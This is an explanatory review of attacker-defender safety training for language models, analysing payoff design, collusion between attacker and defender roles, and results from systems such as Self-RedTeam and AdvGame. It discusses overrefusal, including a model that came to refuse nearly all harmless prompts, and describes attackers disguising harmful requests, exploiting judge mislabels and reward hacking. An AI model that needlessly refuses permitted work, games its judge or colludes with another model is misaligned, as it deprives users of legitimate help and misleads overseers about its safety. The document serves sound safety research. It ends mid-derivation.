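# Payoff design and collusion between roles in attacker-defender training of AI models

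## Zero-sum games, general-sum games and collusion

Attacker-defender training is a family of methods for making language models safer. It trains two roles together, an attacker that writes prompts meant to cause a failure and a defender that answers them. Both learn from the result, so the defender keeps facing new attacks as it learns to resist the old ones. The older method is to collect attacks against a finished model and retrain the model on them, which leaves it vulnerable to attacks the collection missed. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker-defender training run at OpenAI that used about as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs, with rewards that the paper calls "typically asymmetric".

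Some of the guarantees that researchers offer for attacker-defender training come from the theory of zero-sum games, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. If the rewards do not cancel, the two roles may benefit from cooperating, and both may score well without the defender becoming any safer.

### One round of training

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Self-RedTeam, whose training rounds illustrate the general pattern. Each round begins with a seed prompt, a plainly worded request such as "develop a program that deletes government files". The attacker rewrites the seed into something stealthier with the same intent, perhaps by presenting the job as routine maintenance. The defender sees only the rewrite and responds. A judge, in this case a classifier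 called WildGuard, then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. A program turns these labels into two rewards. A harmful response raises the attacker's reward and lowers the defender's by the same amount, and a harmless response does the reverse. Finally, the training algorithm makes one update for each role. In Self-RedTeam both updates change the same model, which plays the two roles under different instructions, while other systems train two separate models.

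The updates use reinforcement learning, which doesn't require example answers for the model to copy. The model produces many outputs, each output receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. Liu and colleagues compute the averages separately for attacker and defender because a single model is learning from opposite signals. The algorithm reinforces any behavior that raises the score, including behavior the designer didn't intend.

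Such a procedure can wander into text that no person would write. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before training. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the algorithm compares the probability under the current model with the probability under the reference model:

penalty = β × sum over tokens of log(current probability / reference probability)

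Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01. A token that has become twice as probable then lowers the reward by about 0.007, and a hundred such tokens lower it by about 0.7, which is a large deduction if a win is worth one point. This deduction is usually called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of the tokens' log probability ratios, averaged over the model's own outputs. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) say in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the penalty is useful because it keeps both roles close to human-readable text, which is a much smaller space to search than all possible strings of tokens.

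### Payoffs that cancel

In game theory, each player in a contest like this has a set of strategies, and every combination of strategies gives each player a payoff, here the average reward over many rounds. A strategy may involve chance, and a language model's normally does because the model samples its words from a probability distribution.

In a zero-sum game, the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. Kandasamy, in the university lecture slides *Two Player Zero Sum Games*, requires only that the total be the same in every outcome, because adding a fixed amount to a player's payoffs doesn't change that player's choices. The two rewards in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) always add up to one, so that game also counts as zero-sum. In a general-sum game, the total can vary, so some outcomes can be better for both players than others.

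In an invented example, the attacker can write a hard attack or a weak one, and the defender can read the prompt carefully or skim it. The attacker's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Defender reads carefully | Defender skims |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard attack** | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |
| **Feeble attack** | −2, 2 | 0, 0 |

A player's best response is the strategy that gives them the highest payoff against a given opponent strategy. The attacker's best response to a skimming defender is a hard attack, which yields 2, while a feeble one yields 0. A hard attack is also the best response to a careful defender, yielding 0 rather than −2. The defender's best response to either kind of attack is careful reading. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The only one in this table is a hard attack with careful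 reading. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and strategies, whether zero-sum or general-sum, has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise.

For two-player zero-sum games there was already an older solution, the minimax value. What payoff can the attacker guarantee, whatever the defender does? A hard attack guarantees 0 and a feeble one only −2, so the answer is 0. How low can the defender hold the attacker? Careful reading holds the attacker to 0, while skimming concedes up to 2, so the answer is again 0. Von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that the two answers agree in every finite two-player zero-sum game once the players may randomise. Write u(x, y) for the attacker's payoff when the attacker plays x and the defender plays y. Then

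max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = V

and V is the value of the game. For safety training the attraction is that an equilibrium becomes a guarantee: a defender at equilibrium concedes no more than V on average to any attacker the game allows, familiar or not. The safety theorem that Liu and colleagues offer for Self-RedTeam assumes a zero-sum game for this sort of reason.

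Two players in a zero-sum game cannot both gain by coordinating. If switching to another outcome gives the attacker three more points, it gives the defender three fewer. The same holds for payoffs averaged over outcomes, so even a private channel or a binding contract could not make both players better off.

All equilibria of such a game also have the same value. To prove this, let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be two equilibria. Since x is a best response to y, switching to x′ cannot help the attacker, so u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y). Since y′ is a best response to x′ and the defender minimises u, u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y). Hence u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x, y). Exchanging the two equilibria gives the opposite inequality, so the payoffs are equal. Nash noted this property in the last paragraph of the 1950 paper and added that it need not hold in general. Kandasamy derives it by showing that the equilibrium strategies of a zero-sum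 game are exactly the strategies with the best guaranteed payoff. Two equilibria with the same value can still involve very different behaviour.

### One changed cell

Suppose the judge now gives each role an extra point for a short, tidy exchange, and that only a weak attack met with skimming and a stock reply produces one. The bottom right cell changes from 0, 0 to 1, 1, and the other three stay the same. The game is now general-sum and contains a joint gain, meaning an outcome that gives both roles a higher payoff than the outcome the designer wants. The designer wants hard attacks and careful reading, which still give each role 0.

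Collusion is behaviour that earns two roles high rewards but defeats the purpose of having them oppose or check each other. It does not require intent or agreement. If training leads one role to attack weakly and the other to skim replies because both score well that way, they are colluding, even if neither model could describe the arrangement.

The extra point makes collusion possible without making it an equilibrium. If the defender skims, the attacker still earns 2 from a hard attack and only 1 from a feeble one. If the attacks are feeble, the defender earns 2 by reading carefully and only 1 by skimming. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each role gains by abandoning the arrangement, and the only equilibrium is the one the designer wanted, with hard attacks and careful reading.

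With a bonus of three points, each role receives 3 points in the collusive cell and would get only 2 by switching alone, so the game now has a second pure-strategy equilibrium. The two equilibria have different payoffs, so the equal-value property no longer holds either. Which one training reaches can depend on where it starts. The attacker gets a higher average payoff from feeble attacks once the defender skims more than two-thirds of the time, and the defender gets a higher average payoff from skimming once more than two-thirds of attacks are feeble. If the roles start past both thresholds, training each on its own reward will tend to move them further into collusion. A joint gain in a payoff table is therefore a reason to check whether either role would do better by switching away from it.

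### The designer as a third party

In the original table, before any bonus, two cells have payoffs of 0, 0, so the players value them equally. The designer prefers the cell with hard attacks and careful reading, which is useful practice, to the one with feeble attacks and skimming, which wastes computing time. The payoffs don't reflect this preference, because the designer is a third party whose interests count only as far as the judge's scores track them. A zero-sum game can therefore still end in an outcome the designer dislikes.

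Paulus and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose payoff is the exact negative of the defender's. This attacker wins whenever the defender produces gibberish, because gibberish neither deflects a harmful request well nor helpfully answers a harmless one. The attacker can therefore win by provoking gibberish, which teaches the defender little about jailbreaks.

Overrefusal, the more familiar case, means refusing a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. A zero-sum payoff can fail to prevent it, as the system built by Wang and colleagues shows. Their judge scores each response from 1 (a refusal or a safe redirection) to 5 (a complete safety failure). The attacker receives (score − 1)/4 and the defender (5 − score)/4. Wang and colleagues say that this coupling prevents degenerate solutions in which both objectives improve at once, and this is true of the judge's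 scores. But the 5,000 training goals are all harmful, so a defender that refused every request would collect the maximum reward in every round. Neither payoff measures helpfulness, so the rewards alone do nothing to discourage this.

Safety training can make a model stop answering almost all harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues compared their system with LLM-LAT, which trains a single model against disturbances to its internal activations. On a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, LLM-LAT removed nearly all harmful responses, but the share of harmless test prompts that the model answered fell from 0.924 to 0.004. On a Qwen model of similar size, that share fell from 0.948 to 0.552. Collusion between roles could not have caused these drops, because LLM-LAT trains no second role. Judged only by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that draw a harmful response, the Llama model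 would look like a success even though it had become useless.

Evaluations have to score both harm and overrefusal. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, and a model that answers everything never overrefuses, so a model can get a perfect score on either measure alone without judging any requests. A payoff that counts only one kind of error has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues address this by drawing half of their seeds from harmless requests that imitate the form of harmful ones, such as "develop a program that reads public government files". The attacker makes these look dangerous while keeping them harmless. Suppose a correct decision earns the defender one point and a wrong one loses it one point. On an even mix of seeds, refusing everything and answering everything both average zero, and a defender has to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones to average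 the full point.

The arrangement depends on a faithfulness check, which tests whether the attacker's rewrite keeps the intent of the seed prompt. Without one, the attacker could turn every harmless seed into a harmful prompt, and refusing everything would again be a best response for the defender.

### Four problems with different causes

Researchers sometimes use the term "collusion" for problems that have little in common. Four of these problems are worth distinguishing because a fix for one may not help with another.

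Payoffs that do not cancel are the most direct source of joint gains. Even a minor reward term can stop payoffs from cancelling. Liu and colleagues, for example, reward each role for following a prescribed output format, and both roles can earn that reward at once. They treat such terms as constraints on the permitted strategies, outside the zero-sum payoff, but this is exact only as the weight on the constraints grows without bound. The KL penalty does not cancel either, because each role has its own and both can reduce theirs by staying near the reference model. When β is small, this common interest is also small, and it need not lead to collusion. Paulus and colleagues go further, arguing that attacker and defender have distinct aims that are not perfectly opposed, so safety training is by nature a general-sum game and a zero-sum payoff misdescribes it.

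A bad equilibrium can arise even in a zero-sum game, where every payoff term cancels between the roles. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) analyses a zero-sum safety game in which the defender gets −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a refusal, and possibly more than 0 for a safe, helpful response to a harmless prompt. In one equilibrium the defender refuses everything. In another it is close to an oracle, safe on harmful prompts and as helpful as possible on the rest. The equal-value property requires both equilibria to have the same payoff, which is zero because the attacker sends only prompts on which the defender cannot get more than zero. The two defenders differ on harmless prompts, which the attacker never sends at equilibrium. The designer may therefore end up with a useless model without any collusion, since the roles have no joint gain to share.

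A stricter definition of equilibrium, the subgame perfect Nash equilibrium, excludes a defender that refuses everything. *MAGIC* (2026), another attacker-defender system, formally defines a sequential game in which the attacker moves first and the defender sees the prompt before answering. In this game, the stricter definition requires the defender to give a best response to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Refusing a harmless question fails this test whenever a helpful answer would earn a higher reward. Training is not guaranteed to reach this equilibrium, though, because rewards directly correct a model only on prompts it encounters. Harmless seeds help by exposing the defender to harmless prompts during training.

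Sharing weights between the attacker and defender raises a separate problem. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes that each player acts independently, without collaboration or communication, and an equilibrium test considers what happens when one player changes strategy alone. A single model that plays both roles fits that test poorly, because every update for the defender also changes the weights the attacker uses. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this weakens the competition. For instance, when the defender resists an attack, the update makes the safe response more probable and the attack less probable, so the model can learn to avoid prompts it already handles without finding harder ones. They describe "implicit coordination or collusion between roles", but "collusion" seems too strong while the rewards still sum to zero, since a weakened attacker scores badly. The shared weights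 do reduce the pressure on the defender, and adjusting the payoffs would not by itself restore it.

One remedy is to freeze the model and give each role its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves that separate adapters remove the interference through shared weights. The roles still affect each other through the data, because the attacker's prompts determine what the defender learns from. Paulus and colleagues use two separate models and object to sharing one, arguing that a model that will write harmful attacks under the right instructions is unsafe as a defender.

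Memory can sustain cooperation only if rounds repeat and the roles have some record of them. With the one-point bonus in the invented table, collusion fails because each role gains by defecting once. If the same two roles met repeatedly and could react to earlier rounds, a role that defected now might lose the bonus later. This kind of punishment can sustain collusion, an effect economists have studied with pricing algorithms. Memory has no such effect in a zero-sum game, because the roles have no joint gain to protect.

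Not every stored record of past rounds provides this kind of memory. Wang and colleagues keep a pool of failed attacks and failed defences and train the model on them again, but neither role consults the pool when it chooses its next move. An attacker would have the memory that a punishment strategy requires if it could read the transcript of its last ten rounds against the same defender.

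## Self-RedTeam: paying the attacker for needless refusals

The attacker in Self-RedTeam succeeds if it draws a harmful response out of the defender or if it sends a benign prompt that the defender refuses. Liu and colleagues added the second condition because a defender that loses points only for harmful responses can avoid losing any by refusing everything.

The attacker rewrites only half of the 26,000 seed prompts, drawn equally from the harmful and benign ones, and the defender receives the rest unchanged. The defender therefore sees equal numbers of plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, plain benign requests, and benign requests that look dangerous. The two players compete only on the rewritten prompts. On the others, the defender trains against a fixed list, as in conventional safety training, and the attacker receives no reward or penalty.

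### The safety theorem

Theorem 1 applies to a simpler game than the one the model plays in training. The attacker sends a prompt, the defender responds, and a reward model scores the pair between −1 and 1, with scores below zero for unsafe responses. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker to lower it. According to the theorem, if the two reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt scores zero or more.

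The proof is by contradiction and relies on the defender's freedom to refuse. Refusing scores zero, so a defender that refused everything would average zero against any attacker. An equilibrium defender cannot do better by switching strategy, so it must already average at least zero, and the attacker must average zero or less. Suppose some prompt would draw an unsafe response from this defender, giving it a score of, say, −0.4. The attacker could then average 0.4 by sending that prompt in every round. But at equilibrium the attacker cannot do better by switching strategy either, so no such prompt exists.

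Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal scores exactly zero because it is safe but unhelpful. The argument holds as long as a refusal never scores below zero. If the defender scored −0.5 for refusing certain prompts, its equilibrium average could be as low as −0.5, and an unsafe response scoring −0.4 would no longer produce a contradiction.

Even when the assumption holds, the theorem is about average scores, so it doesn't rule out rare harmful responses. A language model samples its responses, and a defender that scores 0.5 nineteen times in twenty and −1 for a harmful response the other time still averages 0.425 on that prompt. The theorem also doesn't rule out refusing everything, which scores zero on every prompt and so meets the condition.

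### The payoffs in training

In training, the judge's labels take the place of the single score. Write a for the harm reward and b for the refusal reward, both positive. The defender receives a for a harmless response and loses a for a harmful one. It also receives b for refusing a prompt that the judge labels harmful or answering one that the judge labels benign, and it loses b for the opposite choice. The defender's total is then:

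| Defender's response | Prompt labelled harmful | Prompt labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | a + b | a − b |
| Harmless answer | a − b | a + b |
| Harmful answer | −a − b | b − a |

The attacker receives the negative of each entry, so this part of the game is zero-sum.

The theorem's proof now requires a to be larger than b. Refusing a prompt labelled benign earns a − b, and giving a harmful answer to it earns b − a. If b is larger, the refusal scores below zero, so the defender has no safe fallback. The harmful answer then scores above zero, so a positive score no longer indicates a safe response. If a and b are equal, the harmful answer scores zero and the theorem still fails to exclude it. Liu and colleagues define both rewards only as "specified" values and give no numbers, so readers can't tell whether a exceeded b in the paper's training runs.

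A stronger theorem holds for any positive a and b if we instead assume that the defender can always tell which label the judge will give and can write a harmless answer to every benign prompt. The defender could then get the maximum, a + b, on every prompt, and the same argument shows that it does so at equilibrium. It would therefore neither cause harm nor overrefuse. But this assumes that the defender already has the skill that training is supposed to teach, whereas any model can refuse.

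Making a larger than b keeps the proof valid, but it also means the defender loses little by refusing needlessly. On an even mix of labels, a defender that refuses everything averages a, while a perfect one averages a + b. Blanket refusal therefore earns a/(a + b) of the available reward, which is more than half whenever a exceeds b and two-thirds when a is twice b. Answering benign prompts still earns more, so blanket refusal stops being a best response once the defender can recognise some of them.

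The payoffs also favour refusal when the defender is unsure about a single prompt. Let q be the probability that the judge will label the prompt harmful, and suppose that a full answer would be harmful in exactly those cases. The two choices then earn, on average:

refusing: a + b(2q − 1)

answering: (a + b)(1 − 2q)

Refusing is better when q is greater than b/(a + 2b). That threshold is one-third if a equals b and one-quarter if a is twice b, so a defender maximising its reward should refuse many prompts that are probably benign. But a careful answer that would be harmless whether or not the prompt is benign is better than refusing when q is below one-half. How much the defender overrefuses will therefore depend partly on how well it can write such answers.

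### When the judge mislabels a prompt

The refusal reward depends on the judge's label for the prompt, which is sometimes wrong. The reward rules give the attacker an incentive to seek out such errors, although Liu and colleagues do not report an attacker that learned to do so. When the defender refuses a harmful prompt, the attacker receives −a − b if the judge labels the prompt correctly. If the judge labels it benign, the refusal counts as needless and the attacker receives b − a, which is 2b more.

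The mistake raises the attacker's average reward only if the defender tends to refuse. When the defender answers, a benign label lowers the attacker's reward by 2b. If the defender refuses a share p of these prompts, the mistake changes the attacker's reward by 2b(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one-half and close to 2b when p is close to one. The incentive to make the mistake therefore grows as the defender becomes safer.

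When a is larger than b, the attacker's payoff of b − a is negative. Training can still reinforce the outputs that earn it, because the algorithm reinforces outputs that score above the attacker's own average. Against a strong defender, that average will be near −a − b, which is well below b − a.

The faithfulness reward, c, can cancel the incentive for harmful seeds. The attacker receives c if the judge gives the rewrite the same label as the seed and loses c if the labels differ. When the judge mislabels a rewrite of a harmful seed as benign, the attacker loses c instead of receiving it, a difference of 2c, so its net gain is at most 2b − 2c. If c is at least b, the attacker gains nothing from the mistake.

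The faithfulness reward gives no such protection for benign seeds. Suppose the attacker turns a benign question about household chemicals into a harmful request that the judge still labels benign. The labels match, so the attacker keeps c. If the defender recognises the harm and refuses, the attacker receives b − a + c. A faithful rewrite that the defender answered would have earned −a − b + c. The difference is 2b. Raising c does not reduce it, because the faithfulness check and the refusal reward use the same label, and one wrong label satisfies both.

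The attacker's written instructions make this more likely. For benign seeds, they call for a prompt that can "trick the language model into producing harmful responses" and that a safety classifier will still label as benign. They also define these prompts as free of harmful intent, but an attacker that followed the winning conditions literally would look for prompts that the classifier wrongly labels as benign.

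On these prompts, the defender gets a − b for refusing. If it gives a harmful answer and the judge recognises it as harmful, the defender gets b − a, which is worse as long as a exceeds b. But a judge that has misclassified the prompt may misclassify the answer too, and then the defender gets a + b. Training would therefore reward the defender for complying with harmful requests that the judge cannot recognise. This failure comes from the judge rather than from collusion, since the attacker loses a + b in the same round.

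The opposite mistake encourages overrefusal. The attacker can soften a harmful seed into a harmless prompt that the judge still labels harmful. The labels match again, and the defender gets a − b for answering helpfully but a + b for refusing. To check for either problem, people or a second judge would have to relabel prompts from late in training. The ordinary faithfulness rate would not reveal it, because that rate comes from the same labels.

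### Rewards that do not cancel

The training reward also includes a faithfulness reward, which only the attacker receives, and a format reward, both outside the zero-sum payoff. Each role writes private reasoning, which neither the opponent nor the judge sees, and then its public prompt or response. The role gains f if a program can separate the two parts and loses f otherwise. The harm and refusal rewards cancel when the two roles' totals are added, but the faithfulness and format rewards don't, so the sum can range from −2f − c to 2f + c.

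Apart from a small shared benefit from a low KL penalty, this does not create a joint gain. The sum of the two roles' payoffs is highest when both keep to the format and the attacker is faithful, which is also what the designer wants, so no other outcome can give both roles a higher payoff.

Liu and colleagues reply by treating both rewards as constraints, which does not require an unlimited weight if each player simply maximises its payoff. The attacker's payoff from harm and refusal lies between −a − b and a + b, so an unfaithful rewrite can raise that payoff by at most 2(a + b) but loses the attacker 2c. If c is greater than a + b, an unfaithful rewrite always lowers the attacker's total payoff. But a language model trained with a KL penalty keeps some probability on every output that the reference model might produce, so violations become rarer as the reward grows but never disappear.

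The format constraint held fairly well, with the share of badly formatted outputs falling below 10 percent after about 25 of the 300 training steps. The faithfulness constraint was weaker in a control run that trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender. The attacker kept a high success rate while its faithfulness fell to little more than half. An attacker that ignored the seeds and always wrote harmful prompts would be faithful exactly half the time, so the faithfulness reward seems to have had little effect in this run. Liu and colleagues interpret the result as exploitation and contrast it with self-play. The contrast suggests that the changing defender, as well as the faithfulness reward, kept the self-play attacker from similar exploitation.

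There is a better defence of the zero-sum reasoning, and it does not require large constraint rewards. Write G for the defender's payoff from harm and refusal, A for the attacker's format and faithfulness rewards, and D for the defender's format reward. The attacker receives −G + A and the defender receives G + D. Now subtract D from the attacker's payoff and A from the defender's:

attacker: −G + A − D

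defender: G + D − A

These payoffs sum to zero. Each player's best responses are unchanged, because the player cannot affect the amount subtracted from its payoff. The training game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, even though its rewards do not sum to zero. This argument assumes that the prompt doesn't affect whether the defender keeps to the format. If some prompts make the defender break the format, the attacker can influence D and the equivalence is only approximate.

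The added rewards could still narrow the safety guarantee. An attacker avoids prompts that would forfeit the faithfulness reward, so an equilibrium defender might be unsafe on those prompts. Self-RedTeam's faithfulness check rules out very few prompts, because it compares labels and ignores the topic. Any prompt that the judge labels harmful counts as faithful to any harmful seed. But this also lets an attacker reuse one attack for unrelated seeds without losing any reward. The attacker in the control run did something close to this, repeatedly turning seeds on distant topics into prompts about disinformation campaigns.

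### Harm and compliance after training

Liu and colleagues trained five models: three Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and an "abliterated" version of that Llama model, from which a developer had removed the safety training. They used the abliterated model for their most detailed comparisons because it did not refuse to write attacks.

The table gives its results on WildJailbreak, a public set of synthetic requests that also supplied the training seeds. The test prompts are separate from those seeds and consist of disguised harmful requests and benign requests that look harmful. Some runs also trained the model on ordinary chat examples that it had written before the safety training. The last column averages the share of harmful prompts that drew no harmful response and the share of benign prompts that the model answered.

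| Training | Attack success rate | Benign prompts answered | Average handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.50 |
| Defender alone | 0.695 | 0.944 | 0.62 |
| Self-play | 0.536 | 0.918 | 0.69 |
| Defender alone, with chat examples | 0.432 | 0.894 | 0.73 |
| Self-play, with chat examples | 0.240 | 0.806 | 0.78 |
| Self-play, no reasoning | 0.062 | 0.470 | 0.70 |

Each reduction in the attack success rate comes with a reduction in benign compliance. Self-play with chat examples, the main method, cut attack success from 0.991 to 0.240, but the share of benign prompts answered also fell, from 0.992 to 0.806. Some fall was unavoidable because the starting model answered almost everything, harmful or not. The last column suggests that the model learned to tell harmful prompts from benign ones, and that self-play worked better for this than training the defender alone.

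The size of the advantage is less certain. The main method's figures are averages over eight checkpoints, with a spread of about 0.07 for benign compliance and 0.08 for attack success. Its benign compliance is 0.806, compared with 0.894 for the defender trained alone with chat examples, a gap not much larger than the spread. The difference in attack success is more than twice the spread.

The run without reasoning is the clearest warning against relying on the payoffs. It still rewarded the attacker for needless refusals and had the lowest attack success rate in the table, but the model refused more than half of the benign prompts. The same model answered 92.4% of the benign prompts in XSTest, an easier test of overrefusal, so the problem was concentrated in prompts that an attacker might write. With reasoning and an otherwise identical method, the model answered 91.8% of the harder prompts.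 Reasoning may help the defender recognise a harmless request under alarming wording, which would lower its estimate of q. Liu and colleagues credit the reasoning with reducing overrefusal, but the ablation does not show how.

Models that started with their safety training intact lost less benign compliance. On the ordinary Llama model, the main method lowered attack success on the same test from 0.675 to 0.192, while benign compliance fell from 0.984 to 0.908. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, attack success fell from 0.864 to 0.484 and compliance from 0.992 to 0.976. Both models answered slightly more of the benign XSTest prompts than before.

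Training also weakened some abilities that the payoffs don't measure. All five models became worse at following precise instructions, such as length limits, on the IFEval benchmark. The largest Qwen model fell from 0.804 to 0.743. Scores on tests of general knowledge barely changed. Without the chat examples, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate on a chat benchmark dropped from 35 to 15 percent, and adding them restored it fully. The payoffs don't include conversational quality, so Liu and colleagues had to protect it with separate training.

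The results might also reflect reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting weaknesses in the judge. This concern is harder to dismiss because the developers of WildGuard, the training judge, also built the evaluation suite that supplies most of the safety tests. Liu and colleagues respond with a comparison that uses a second judge, but both benign-compliance scores dip there, so it is weaker evidence for the refusal side of the payoff than for the harm side.

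A separate analysis gives some indirect evidence that the self-play attacker was not relying on a single flaw in the judge. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o, which played no part in the training rewards, sort about 250 attacks from each kind of attacker into 35 known jailbreak tactics. The attacker trained alone wrapped the request in a detailed story in 86.3 percent of cases, while the self-play attacker's most common tactic accounted for 29.8 percent. An attacker that had found one reliable flaw in the judge would probably use one tactic most of the time, as the attacker trained alone did. Still, several tactics can exploit the same flaw, and the analysis did not check whether the judge had labelled the prompts correctly.

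As a side effect of the training, the attacker sometimes refused to write the attack. This could be mistaken for collusion because it gives the defender an easy round, but the attacker gets nothing in return. The ordinary Llama model refused in 1,144 of 4,527 sampled cases, or about 25 percent, compared with 7 percent for the abliterated version and about 0.1 percent or less for the Qwen models. For a harmful seed, the judge would normally label the refusal benign and the defender would respond harmlessly, leaving the attacker with its worst possible payoff, −a − b − c before the format reward. Liu and colleagues attribute the refusals to Llama's existing safety training, which affects the attacker because the two roles share weights.

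### Rewards that always sum to one

Wang and colleagues claim that rewards which always sum to one keep both objectives from improving at once, but their training curves show that this protection is limited. The attacker's and defender's average rewards mirror each other around 0.5 when the model trains only on new rounds, but both trend upwards when it also replays past failures from a stored pool.

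Both averages can rise even though the two rewards in every exchange sum to one, probably because the averages cover different exchanges. The pool stores goals for the attacker to try again and finished attack prompts for the defender to answer again. If the defender refuses a stored prompt that once fooled it, it scores 1, but no attacker wrote a prompt in that round, so no attacker need record the matching 0. The pool also admits only items that scored below 0.5, which leaves plenty of room for improvement on replay. Wang and colleagues describe the rising curves as progress "beyond a purely reactive, zero-sum interaction". The curves are compatible with real progress by both roles, but they involve no joint gain within any single exchange. Using rising rewards as a sign of collusion would require comparing the two roles on the same rounds.

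The defender became much harder to attack. On a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the success rate of GCG, an automated search for text strings that defeat a model's safeguards, fell from 85.2 to 1.7 percent. The rate was 4.7 percent without replay and 5.8 percent with separate models for the two roles. The last comparison is evidence for sharing weights that critics of the practice need to account for.

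There is less evidence on overrefusal. On OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts that models tend to reject, the three models that Wang and colleagues tested refused between 24.1 and 25.3 percent, while the four competing defences refused between 28.0 and 36.2 percent. The comparison includes no undefended model, so it is unclear how many of the refusals the training caused. The defender probably kept answering the other three-quarters because the starting models already answered such prompts and the training was brief, with three iterations at a low learning rate. Longer training on only harmful goals could make the defender refuse more safe prompts without lowering its reward.

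## AdvGame: an attacker with a different goal, not the opposite one

Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame around their view that safety training is not a zero-sum game. It trains two separate models and gives the attacker its own goal. On a harmful seed, the attacker earns a reward when the defender complies, and the defender earns one for deflecting the request. On a benign seed, the attacker tries to provoke a deflection and the defender tries to comply.

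In the judge's instructions, deflecting means engaging with the user without providing what they asked for. A good deflection might explain the general science or suggest a safer related topic, while a flat refusal counts as a poor one.

### Why compliance and deflection are not opposites

A response can fail at both goals or partly achieve both, so these payoffs are not zero-sum. The table gives invented scores out of ten for four responses to a harmful prompt.

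| Response | Compliance (attacker's payoff) | Deflection (defender's payoff) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Full compliance | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-compliant mixture | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If the game were zero-sum, the attacker's payoff would be the negative of the defender's. On a harmful seed, the attacker would get −9 for the good deflection, −6 for the mixture, and 0 for either full compliance or gibberish. On a benign seed, where the defender's payoff is the compliance score, the attacker would get −9 for full compliance and 0 for gibberish. An attacker that could provoke gibberish would therefore need no other skill to get its best payoff on either kind of seed, whereas gibberish brings it no reward under AdvGame's payoffs.

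A zero-sum payoff cannot make any outcome bad for both roles. If the score treats gibberish as a success for the defender, the defender gains an incentive to produce it. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system called AdvGRPO with opposed rewards of this kind. On a harmful prompt, a judge scores how far the response fulfils the harmful objective, from 0 to 1. The attacker receives that score, A, and the defender receives 1 − A. An incoherent response fulfils nothing, so it would earn the defender nearly the full reward. Bullwinkel and colleagues added a rule against one version of this, which cuts the defender's reward to zero if more than 30 percent of the letters in its response to an English request are non-Latin.

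That rule also suggests a reply to Paulus and colleagues. A designer can keep opposed rewards and block particular kinds of gibberish separately, and the KL penalty already discourages most of them. The published ablations don't test AdvGame with a zero-sum payoff, so the gibberish argument is based on reasoning about incentives, not on a measured failure.

### Where both roles could gain

The half-compliant mixture, such as a response that opens with warnings and then gives away some of the steps, has the highest combined payoff in the table. Compared with a good deflection, it gives the attacker five more points and the defender three fewer. If the attacker could transfer four points to the defender, both would do better than under a good deflection, with the attacker getting 2 instead of 1 and the defender 10 instead of 9. But training offers no way to transfer reward, and the defender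 alone decides what to write, so a best-responding defender chooses the good deflection and gets 9.

Both roles do gain from a half-compliant response if the safe alternative is a flat refusal. The judge's scoring guide gives a refusal between 3 and 5 for deflection, but it gives 6 or 7 to a response "leaking minor operational details while staying informative". If a refusal scores 4 for deflection and 0 for compliance, the half-compliant response gives both roles a higher payoff, although most designers would prefer the refusal.

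A best-responding defender still avoids the leak, because a good deflection scores higher than a refusal or a slight leak. But training compares only the responses the model produces, so an unskilled defender that produced one refusal and one slight leak would learn to prefer the leak. Scoring any leak below a plain refusal would remove this joint gain while still giving a good deflection the highest score.

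### One training step

The attacker sees a seed and its label, harmful or benign, and writes two new prompts. Its instructions define faithfulness to the seed differently for each label. For a harmful seed, an answer to a new prompt must also answer the seed, so the attacker cannot soften the request. For a benign seed, an answer to the seed must also answer the new prompt, so the attacker cannot add a harmful request. This definition is stricter than Self-RedTeam's comparison of labels, if the judge applies it correctly.

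A faithfulness judge checks both prompts, and the defender writes two responses to each one that passes. The defender sees only the prompt. A second judge compares each pair of responses and picks the better one, based on deflection for harmful seeds and compliance for benign ones.

AdvGame then compares the attacker's two prompts. If only one is faithful, it wins, and if neither is, AdvGame skips the seed. If both are faithful, a judge compares the defender's better response to each, this time with the criterion reversed. Using the better responses trains the attacker against a slightly stronger defender than the current one.

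These choices produce pairs of winners and losers but no numerical rewards. AdvGame learns from them with direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which starts from the usual aim of maximising reward minus the KL penalty. For a response y to a prompt x, the solution is

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, R is the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms for two responses and subtracting eliminates Z:

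R(y₁) − R(y₂) = β × [log(π\*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π\*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))]

A difference in reward therefore corresponds to a difference in how far the model has moved from its reference. DPO assumes that the chance of y₁ beating y₂ is σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. It then adjusts the model to make the judge's choices more likely:

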